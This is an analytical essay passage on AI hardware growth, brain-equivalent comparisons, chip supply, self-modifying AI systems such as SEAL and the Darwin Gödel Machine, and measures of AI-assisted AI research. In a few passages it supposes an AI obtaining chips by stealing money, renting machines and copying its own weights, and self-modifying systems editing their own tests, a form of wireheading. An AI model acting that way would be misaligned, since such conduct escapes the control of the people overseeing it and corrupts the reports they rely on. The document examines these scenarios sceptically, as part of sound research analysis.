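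### Growth rates and what they measure

The published growth rates for AI hardware differ because they measure different things over different periods:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | up to March 2025 |
| Their power requirement | 2.0 times | up to March 2025 |
| Their hardware cost | 1.9 times | up to March 2025 |
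| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 3.3 times | 2022 to 2025 |
| The same | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| Largest data centre, by computing power | 3.3 times | since August 2024 |
| Largest data centre, by electrical power | 2.3 times | since mid-2024 |

The supercomputer figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which found that performance per watt improved by 1.34 times per year, almost entirely because of better chips. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in cost shows that each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before. Most of the growth in performance therefore came from higher spending rather than cheaper computing.

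Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 per year. It grows faster than the supercomputers do because developers can also train for longer, use a larger share of their chips, or switch to shorter number formats. None of these can continue indefinitely. For example, a company that doubled the length of its training runs every year would soon be finishing models that were already out of date. It is hard to tell from outside whether the trend continued in 2026, because companies publish few of the necessary figures. At five times per year, a run in mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, but the largest known run is still Grok 4's, at 5×10^26 FLOP.

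Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate, measured without skipping any multiplications, by the H100's. The chip counts come from company accounts, statements and analysts' reports, and most of the estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low.

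Epoch AI's *AI chip production* fitted a trend to quarterly sales and found growth of 3.3 times per year since 2022 (range 2.7 to 4.1). That period includes an unusual surge in 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's newer analysis, from October 2026, found growth of 2.5 times per year since 2024. It also found some signs of a further slowdown, but these weren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before sales of NVIDIA's Rubin chips began. Over five years, extending the trend since 2022 gives a projection four times higher than extending the trend since 2024.

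Both rates describe new chips sold per quarter, which writers sometimes confuse with the number of chips in use. Sales and the number of chips in use grow at the same rate only after sales have grown steadily for some time. Peak computing speed can also be a poor guide to how much useful work chips can do. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times.

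### One data centre in brain equivalents

A data centre's power can be converted into brain equivalents, meaning the data centre's operations per second divided by an estimate of the brain's. For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. The site's computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts, excluding cooling.

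1. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* quotes a company filing that pairs 220,000 additional GB300 accelerators with just over 400 megawatts, or about 1,800 watts each.
2. At that rate, 946 megawatts can power about 520,000 accelerators.
3. Each of them has about 2.5 times the peak rate of an H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts at 1.98×10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. That makes 5×10^15 per accelerator and 2.6×10^21 for the site.
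4. Dividing by 10^15 gives 2.6 million brain equivalents, and dividing by 10^16 gives 260,000.

Epoch AI's own estimate for the site is 15 percent lower, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents or 2.2×10^21 FLOP/s, which corresponds to about 440,000 accelerators. The difference is well within the uncertainty, since Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time.

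Dividing the site's power by the power rating of the chip alone, which is 1,400 watts for this generation, leaves out the rest of each server and overestimates the number of accelerators by about 30 percent. It is also a mistake to read 1,112,000 H100-equivalents as 1,112,000 chips.

Electrical power is also a rough guide to computing power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put another site, New Carlisle, with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 in November. But Epoch AI credits New Carlisle with only about 700,000 H100-equivalents, presumably because its chips do less arithmetic per watt.

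At a more realistic 20 to 40 percent of its peak rate, Colossus 2 would perform 4×10^20 to 9×10^20 operations per second. This is equivalent to 440,000 to 880,000 human brains if one brain performs 10^15 operations per second, and a tenth as many if it performs 10^16.

Brain equivalents are also a poor way to count AI workers. Mistral's Large 4 needs about 10^13 FLOP/s to write 100 tokens per second. At a tenth of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could do enough arithmetic to run 22 million copies, a hundred times its 220,000 brain equivalents at 10^16 FLOP/s per brain. The actual number would be lower because each copy needs memory for its own text. Whether those copies could do the work of 22 million people depends on the model's abilities.

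### All AI chips and all brains

The newest world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Assuming that chips take three months to go into service, 16 million of these were running, with a combined peak rate of 3.2×10^22 FLOP/s. Sharma used data centres' electricity consumption to reach a similar figure for 2024, a sustained rate of 2×10^21 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s.

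Eight billion people at 10^16 operations per second each come to 8×10^25, or roughly 10^26. The table compares this total with the chips, using several estimates for the brain:

| Operations per second for one brain | Colossus 2, in brain equivalents | All running AI chips, end of 2025 | The chips as a share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 220 million | 3.2 billion | 40 percent |
| 10^15 | 2.2 million | 32 million | 0.4 percent |
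| 10^16 | 220,000 | 3.2 million | 0.04 percent |
| 10^17 | 22,000 | 320,000 | 0.004 percent |

Because Carlsmith's range for the brain is so wide, a writer can claim that the same AI chips already amount to nearly half of humanity or to the population of one medium-sized city.

The choice of brain estimate matters less for forecasting when the chips will catch up, because hardware is growing fast. If the number of H100-equivalents grew 2.5 times per year, the chips would match humanity's total at the end of 2031 with a brain estimate of 10^15 operations per second, and in the middle of 2034 with 10^16. Each tenfold increase in the estimate would delay the date by only two and a half years.

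But the growth would have to continue until then, which is doubtful because of the power it would need. At Colossus 2's 850 watts per H100-equivalent, the chips running at the end of 2025 would need about 14 gigawatts. By mid-2034, the chips in use would have to perform 2,500 times as many operations. If chips keep becoming 1.34 times as efficient each year, they will be 12 times as efficient by then and will need about 200 times as much power, or 2,800 gigawatts. By Sharma's figures, this is 60 times what all data centres used in 2024 and about 14 percent of all the energy humanity uses. Growth to the earlier date would need about 600 gigawatts, which is still more than 12 times what data centres used in 2024 and almost four times the 160 gigawatts that eight billion human brains use.

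Matching humanity's combined computing power would also be extremely expensive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $16,000 per brain equivalent if a brain performs 10^15 operations per second and $160,000 if it performs 10^16. At the higher price, matching humanity would cost about $1,300 trillion, more than ten times the world's annual economic output. Cheaper chips would reduce this, but at an improvement of 1.3 times per year, the price would take more than eight years to fall to a tenth.

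AI systems could become numerous without matching humanity's total operations per second. Shiller estimated that there could be hundreds of millions of "digital minds", AI systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The 95 percent range around his estimates covers several orders of magnitude. He expected most of these systems to be assistants, virtual friends and game characters, and thought that demand for them would limit their numbers more than computing power would. But Epoch AI warned in May 2026, in *Is a compute crunch coming*, that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, especially for agents that work with long texts. Shiller's view may hold for companions that are idle most of the day, but agents that work continuously need far more hardware per copy.

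### Who supplies the hardware

No single AI system has access to all these chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI had been expanding much faster than the industry overall. Its computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, while the electricity available to it rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Part of that growth came from increasing its share of the world's chips, and that share can't keep rising at the same pace for long.

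OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but its competitor Anthropic is one of the users. Whether a copy of Anthropic's model Claude can run there depends on a contract between the two companies.

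These companies pay for the growth with revenue and with money from investors and lenders. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the four biggest spenders invested almost $172 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 77 percent more than a year earlier. That was more than they invested in all of 2023, though not all of the money went into AI hardware. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

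A capable model influences how much hardware it gets, because customers pay to use it and its developer can spend the income on more chips. But people decide whether to buy those chips, and they can give them to another model instead.

An AI system could also try to get hardware without its developer's help. It would have to earn or steal money, rent machines, copy its weights onto them and keep them running. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on separate tasks of this kind, but success at these is weak evidence that a model could carry out the whole plan. If a plan has ten steps and a model manages each of them 80 percent of the time, it will complete all ten only about 11 percent of the time, unless it notices and repairs its mistakes. Outside a test, it would also have to deal with companies that check identities and payments and can switch off its machines. Even a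 system that succeeded might get only enough chips to run some copies of itself, far fewer than a $36 billion data centre holds.

Governments can also limit the supply of chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, where Huawei's data centre in Horinger runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that data centre's computing power at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. The restrictions don't stop every shipment. Epoch AI found that trade records for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with about $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

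### What could slow the growth

Pilz and colleagues projected that, if their trends continued to June 2030, the leading AI supercomputer would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought industry could probably supply the chips and the money, and that power would be the harder problem.

Construction plans support the trend up to 2028 but not beyond. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Adding 20 percent for cooling and other overheads brings this to about 2.7 gigawatts. This nearly matches the trend, since the leading supercomputer of March 2025 needed 300 megawatts, and doubling that every year gives about 2.8 gigawatts by the same quarter. But the five largest planned sites add up to only 9.1 gigawatts, about as much as a single supercomputer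 would need in 2030 if the trend continued. Developers could train one model across several sites, as Pilz and colleagues expected. Running many copies of a model across sites is easier, because the copies rarely need to exchange data quickly.

Developers have announced larger campuses, but Epoch AI counts a site only once construction has started and it has a significant chance of completion. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid power plants. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the developer has to obtain turbines, fuel and permits. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

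Data centers can fall behind even short-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The estimate in August was 1.1 million, and the site's power hadn't increased by November. Epoch AI now projects 1.8 million for the first quarter of 2027. A delay of a few months makes little difference to a ten-year forecast, but it matters to an argument in which an AI system expands its hardware within days.

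Chips depend on factories that take years to build. Memory is a particular concern because it made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If memory prices doubled, an accelerator's components would cost almost two-thirds more. Output can still rise quickly where manufacturers have prepared for it. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom doubled the total computing power of its shipments of TPUs, which are Google-designed accelerators. The third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the computing power manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

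Money may become a limit later. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five largest owners would invest more cash in the third quarter than their operations generated. Companies that do this must borrow, sell shares or use up savings. A study of Anthropic that Epoch AI published in August concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but that conclusion depends on investors continuing to expect large profits. If spending on leading supercomputers stayed level, their performance would grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper. At 1.3 times per year, it would double about every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

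## Working out what access to its own code lets an AI system change

Extra chips let an AI system run more copies or work longer, but they don't change how it works. The fourth step of the argument is that an AI system can also read and rewrite its own program. The benefit depends on which part of the system it can change.

### What Yudkowsky, Sotala and Bostrom claimed

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described what a mind could gain by inspecting and redesigning itself. People can think about their own thoughts, but they can't observe or adjust how their brains form memories, direct attention or strengthen skills. A mind built for self-modification could observe and adjust these processes. Yudkowsky also imagined a sense for code that would let a mind perceive a program's structure as directly as people see the objects in a room. He thought a mind with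 this sense might program better than people even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive.

Human knowledge has grown faster and faster, but the brains that produce it have stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. His central claim was about the feedback in strong self-improvement, where the changes also make the improver more intelligent, so it can find changes that it couldn't have found before.

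Yudkowsky attached several conditions that the five-step argument leaves out. A young AI would understand only small parts of itself, and could improve them only where its programmers supplied a clear measure of success. At first it would do no more than an optimising compiler, a tool that makes a program faster without changing what it does. Later it might improve a few components, then take over a significant share of the work while the programmers still supplied nearly all the creativity. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He also warned that the strengths of ordinary computer programs don't automatically carry over to an AI that runs on a computer.

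Sotala wrote that a digital mind could change its algorithms, its mental modules and its motivation. To show how much algorithms can improve, he cited a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is one well-studied problem, and human researchers found the better algorithms without access to their own brains. The example therefore shows how much a program can be improved, but not whether humans or AI systems will make the improvements.

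A module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information, as parts of the brain specialise in vision. AI Impacts repeats Bostrom's suggestion that an artificial mind could have modules for engineering, programming or business strategy, where people rely on slow general reasoning. Sotala added that a better module for designing modules would have an especially large effect.

Changes to motivation could remove boredom and fatigue, but Sotala considered them risky. A mind might alter itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't, a failure known as wireheading, and then no longer want to repair the damage. He was also unsure how soon any of this would matter, because the first AIs might have worse limitations than people and need much time and effort to improve (Sotala, 2010, *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*).

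### Read, copy, edit, test and undo

These claims depend on five operations that are routine for software. A programmer can read a file, copy it, edit the copy, test the edited copy, and go back to the original if the edit fails. Each of these is impossible or very crude with a living brain. Nobody can read all its connections or copy it for experiments. Drugs and surgery do change brains, but doctors can't return a brain to an exact earlier state.

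Bostrom's example was a detailed simulation of a brain. A researcher could add neurons to one area of its cortex, or make them fire more easily, and see what happened. Sotala imagined a mind that makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, each with a different change, tests them over a long period and deletes those that are no better. This approach doesn't require much understanding, because the tests show which changes help.

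Copying and deleting software take little time and computation, so most of the effort goes into testing. Suppose two versions of a system each solve about half of a set of tasks. Distinguishing a ten-percentage-point improvement from luck takes about 200 tasks per version, but a one-point improvement takes about 20,000, because detecting a difference a tenth the size takes 100 times as many tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat. Software that can undo any edit still needs a good way to decide which edits to undo, and tests can miss problems that appear only after months of use.

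### What each part of a trained network allows

A current AI system consists of source code, training data and a training procedure, weights, and a scaffold:

| Part | Who can read it | Who can write to it | How predictable an edit is | What a change costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The developer, often users, and the model if it has access to the files | The same, with permission | Fairly predictable, as in any program | Minutes to days of tests |
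| Source code for training and running | The developer's staff, and models that work for them as programmers | The same, usually after a review | Good for speed, poor for what a newly trained model will be able to do | Little for a faster routine, a new training run for a new network design |
| Training data and procedure | The developer's staff, though there is far too much text for anyone to read | Staff, and models that write or select training text | Rough, based on smaller trial runs | Seconds for a small adjustment, weeks on thousands of chips for a full run |
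| Weights | Anyone who has the file, but only as numbers | Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware | Poor, except for some narrow edits | Seconds for a small adjustment, plus tests for side effects |

The scaffold fits the original claim best, because a model can read all of it and anyone can reverse a bad edit. But better tools only help a model use the abilities it already has, without giving it the knowledge or skill that further training might.

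AI companies already have models write much of their source code. Edits that make the code faster are easy to check, because the new version should produce the same results as the old one. But the value of an edit to the network's design appears only after training, which took about three weeks for the first stage of Beam alone. Developers therefore try ideas on small networks first and hope that the results carry over to large ones.

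Weights are the easiest part of an AI system to change, since a one-line program can alter a billion of them. They are also the hardest to change well, because the file contains no explanation of what any of them does. A language model also can't look at its own weights while it runs. The chips multiply by them, but the model's input is only the text, images or other data that someone supplies. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) judged it infeasible to show a model its weights. Even at one token per weight, the larger of their two models would have had to read 7 billion tokens.

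Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's weights do. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found millions of patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to recognisable subjects. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in answers about other things. In 2025, they traced the steps by which a later model reached particular answers, but got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other researchers have looked for the weights that hold individual facts in order to edit them. These methods can explain or change some of what a model does, but as of 2026, no published method lets an engineer read a leading model's weights like a program and predict what an arbitrary edit would do.

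### The DNA objection

Reading one's own code doesn't bring the ability to improve it. People have a kind of source code too, in their DNA. *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, opens with the objection that anyone can have their DNA sequenced for a few thousand dollars, yet nobody has used this to set off an intelligence explosion.

Other participants gave four replies. People can read their DNA but can't rewrite their brains, whereas an AI would probably have write access. DNA is also the wrong code to look at, because it contains the instructions for building a brain, not the algorithms the brain runs. Testing a change to DNA would take years, because a child has to grow up first, while a programmer can test new software quickly. Finally, biologists find DNA almost unreadable, while code written by people is much easier to follow.

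The replies work well for the hand-written programs that most participants seem to have had in mind. For a neural network, only the point about write access clearly still applies. The source code of a language model is much like DNA, because it describes how to build the network, not what the network has learned. The weights hold what it has learned, but they are as hard to read as DNA. Testing a change also takes longer than in ordinary software if it requires a new training run, though a run of several weeks is still far shorter than a human childhood.

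The objection is right that reading isn't enough, but it doesn't show that self-modification will fail. Brains improved through evolution without anything reading their design, because mutations that helped tended to spread. An AI developer can try changes much faster and choose which ones to try. The objection is weakest for edits to a scaffold, which a model can read, write and test within hours.

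### Brains keep changing, and deployed models mostly don't

In everyday use, an AI program often changes less than a brain does, although the five-step argument contrasts a fixed brain with a changeable program. Bostrom acknowledged that the details of a brain's connections can change within days. A deployed language model normally keeps the same weights. The model can use notes that the scaffold saved from earlier tasks, but it has to read them again each time.

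Developers have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. If the weights changed after release, the earlier safety and quality tests would no longer apply to the model people were using. New training can also make a network worse at what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning look for ways to keep adding knowledge without this loss.

Zweiger and colleagues built a system called SEAL, in which a language model helps to train itself. In their main experiment, the model read a short passage and wrote a list of statements that followed from it. A program then trained a small set of additional weights on the passage and the statements, and the updated model had to answer questions without seeing the passage. The researchers generated several lists per passage, found the one that raised the score most, and trained the model to write more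 lists like it. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered correctly:

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
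| Passage and the model's own statements, after it learned to write better ones | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Learning to write better statements added 7.3 percentage points when the model studied one passage, but only 2.8 when it studied 200 together. After two rounds of this training, the model's statements worked better than those written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, and later rounds added little. Zweiger and colleagues suspected that the model had quickly settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts. They chose passages that the model could already understand when given the text, so the experiment tested whether it could remember a text, not whether it could learn something beyond its ability.

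In a second experiment, a smaller model chose the training settings for visual puzzles from a menu that people had written. It succeeded on 72.5 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent before it learned how to choose. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a set of human-designed settings solved all of them, so the model was rediscovering good settings that people already had.

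SEAL changed the weights and part of the training data, but not the network's design or the method of updating the weights. People wrote the questions that determined the score. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a model could in principle write any program for updating itself, including one that changes its scaffold. Both studies let the model supply only training data and a few settings, because the full range of possible updates is too large to search and test.

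As SEAL's model learned from one passage after another, it gradually did worse on questions about the earlier ones. Its performance didn't collapse completely, and its training hadn't rewarded it for retaining earlier material, so a better method might well reduce the loss. The process was also slow. Each list took 30 to 45 seconds to test, so testing the 500 lists in two rounds one after another would have taken about four to six hours, even though the model had far fewer weights than the leading ones and the passages were only a few paragraphs long.

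### Changing only on proof

The purest form of self-modification is a theoretical design that allows a program to change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine's initial program has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The programmer also gives it axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and the measure of success, or utility. A typical utility is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

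u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value. The machine tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs. It rewrites its program only once it has proved that switching now gives a higher u than leaving the program as it is.

A proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile, because the comparison already includes the chance that the machine may find an even better rewrite later if it leaves its program alone and continues searching. Schmidhuber concluded that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial method of search. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

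A Gödel machine must ignore every change to its code that it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a few good rewrites might be out of reach even with unlimited computing power. In practice, limits on time and memory matter much more. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for an AI programmer. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder the model in another. Nobody today can write down axioms that would prove whether the tool helps, so a Gödel machine built around a language model would probably never change anything important in its own code.

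### Rewriting the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system started with a single coding agent, a program that let the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet run commands and edit files. It then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, with better odds for agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. Have that agent study the records of its own test results and propose a new feature for itself.
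3. Have it edit its own code to add the feature.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the share that the best agent solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, while the original agent could only handle whole files. They had also begun to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. The model's weights and the rules for managing the archive and picking agents from it never changed. People had built the benchmarks used to score the agents.

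A rise of 30 points on up to 200 problems is too large to be luck, but picking the best of many agents exaggerates the gain. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 problems used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent when Zhang and colleagues tested the same agents on the whole benchmark.

The best evidence that self-modification itself helped comes from a control experiment in which the original agent made all the changes. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents in the full system were better at making further improvements. Keeping an archive of earlier versions also mattered. Two versions in the best agent's ancestry scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only the latest version had trouble recovering from bad edits.

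The new scaffold also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one 59.5 percent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23 and 33 percent. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a very simple agent, and their best agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, but not as good as the best commercial ones. So much of the improvement may have consisted of catching up with known techniques.

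A run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model usage fees. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would bring further improvement, but they expected the fixed model to limit what any scaffold could achieve. They suggested that a future version could rewrite its own training program and produce a new model, but they didn't attempt this because it would have taken far more computing power.

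### Improving the code that trains the model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, gets closer to that goal indirectly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a language model inside an evolutionary process. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting points for new changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first has to supply instructions, an initial program and the evaluator.

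One of the programs Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve was a routine used to train Gemini, the family of models that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes. The company reported that the new version ran 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5 percent of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5 percent, so any larger gain had to come from other parts of the code.

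In Yudkowsky's stages, this is close to what an optimising compiler does. A faster routine that gives the same results makes the next model cheaper but not more intelligent, unless the developer spends the savings on more training. AlphaEvolve itself benefits only after people train a new Gemini and connect it to the system. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve doesn't adjust the model's weights during a search, and contrasts it with TTT-Discover, which trains a model further on the problem it is trying to solve.

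The evaluator limits what AlphaEvolve can improve and how quickly. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) says evaluation is often a bottleneck and mentions a time limit of 1,000 seconds per program in one use of AlphaEvolve. If 10,000 candidates each took that long, a single machine would need about 116 days, which is why AlphaEvolve tests many of them in parallel. Writing a good evaluator can take even longer. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. An evaluator is much harder to write for a goal such as "better at research" than for the speed of a routine, which is easy to measure.

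### Later systems and the parts that stay fixed

Several later projects let agents change parts that were fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that an agent that is good at coding tests is also good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine drops this assumption. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it guides the search with a measure based on clades, each consisting of an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can still count as promising if its descendants do well. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem and so doesn't need a long search beforehand.

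Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes further by making the procedure for modifying agents editable too. This is nearer to what Yudkowsky meant by strong self-improvement, because a change can directly affect how the system looks for its next change, but the system still doesn't redesign the network it runs on. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent with better results across different kinds of task. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), the coding agent stays fixed, while the guidance and skills that steer it compete for the best scores. The paper also notes that people still design the search process in most systems for evolving code.

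Future systems will probably be able to change more of these parts, but there is a good reason to stop them from changing how they are scored. If a system could edit its own tests, the simplest way to raise its score might be to make the tests easier, a form of the wireheading that Sotala described. Zhang and colleagues also warned that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the omission worse with each generation. They ran their agents in isolated environments, recorded every change, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. These safeguards were practical because the agents edited only readable Python code. If an agent changed its weights instead, a reviewer could see which numbers were different but would have to rely mostly on tests to learn the effect.

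## Measuring whether AI work speeds up AI development

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds are still mostly experimental. At AI companies in 2026, self-modification is usually less direct. Models write code, run experiments and prepare training data for their successors, while people decide what to build. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic described this as a feedback loop in its filing for a stock-market listing. Because weights are hard to edit by hand, the practical way to get a better model is to train a new one, and much of that work is ordinary programming and research.

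How much the loop achieves depends on the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI development goes with AI help than it would without. Nobody can observe this directly, because no company runs a second copy of itself that has no AI. Companies and outside researchers measure other things instead, listed here from the least informative to the most:

| Measure | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
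|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | How much typing people hand over | The total amount of useful code may not have changed |
| Tasks that AI completes | Which kinds of work AI can do | The tasks left to people may set the pace |
| Speed on a fixed task | How models compare with each other and with people | The task may be a small part of the job |
| Output of a whole team | Whether individual gains survive review and coordination | Extra staff or chips also raise output |
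| Rate at which new models improve | Whether development has sped up | The cause may be something other than AI help |

The measures in the lower rows track the research speed-up more closely, but it is harder to tell how much of the change in them is due to AI. For example, a company can trace lines of code to its model but can't be sure why its newest model is better than the last.

Most existing data are benchmark scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that these may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. It proposes also tracking quantities such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. A rising share might mean that machines are taking over work from staff, but the share would also rise if chips became more expensive.

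### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher. By September, according to the filing, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of contributions.

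The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether development has sped up. If a programmer who used to type 100 lines a day now has Claude write 90 of them, Claude's share goes from zero to 90 percent while output stays the same. The amount of code per engineer is a more useful measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. From July to September, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The later figure is even less plausible as a measure of productivity, because it would mean that engineers became more than five times as productive within one quarter.

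OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself judged that its system met this description, based on its own measurements. It used an AI agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

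OpenAI's research organisation also used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the whole research process. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that at AL3 ("collaborates") AI can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 ("leads") it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put less than 1 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own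 models produced the ratings by examining Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose the 26 percent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the researchers' time and now takes none. If the remaining work went at its old speed, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If the remaining work also went twice as fast, research would be about 2.7 times as fast. The speed-up could also be below 1.35, because people still have to supervise the work Claude leads.

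Anthropic's fixed task is closer to an experiment. The company gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

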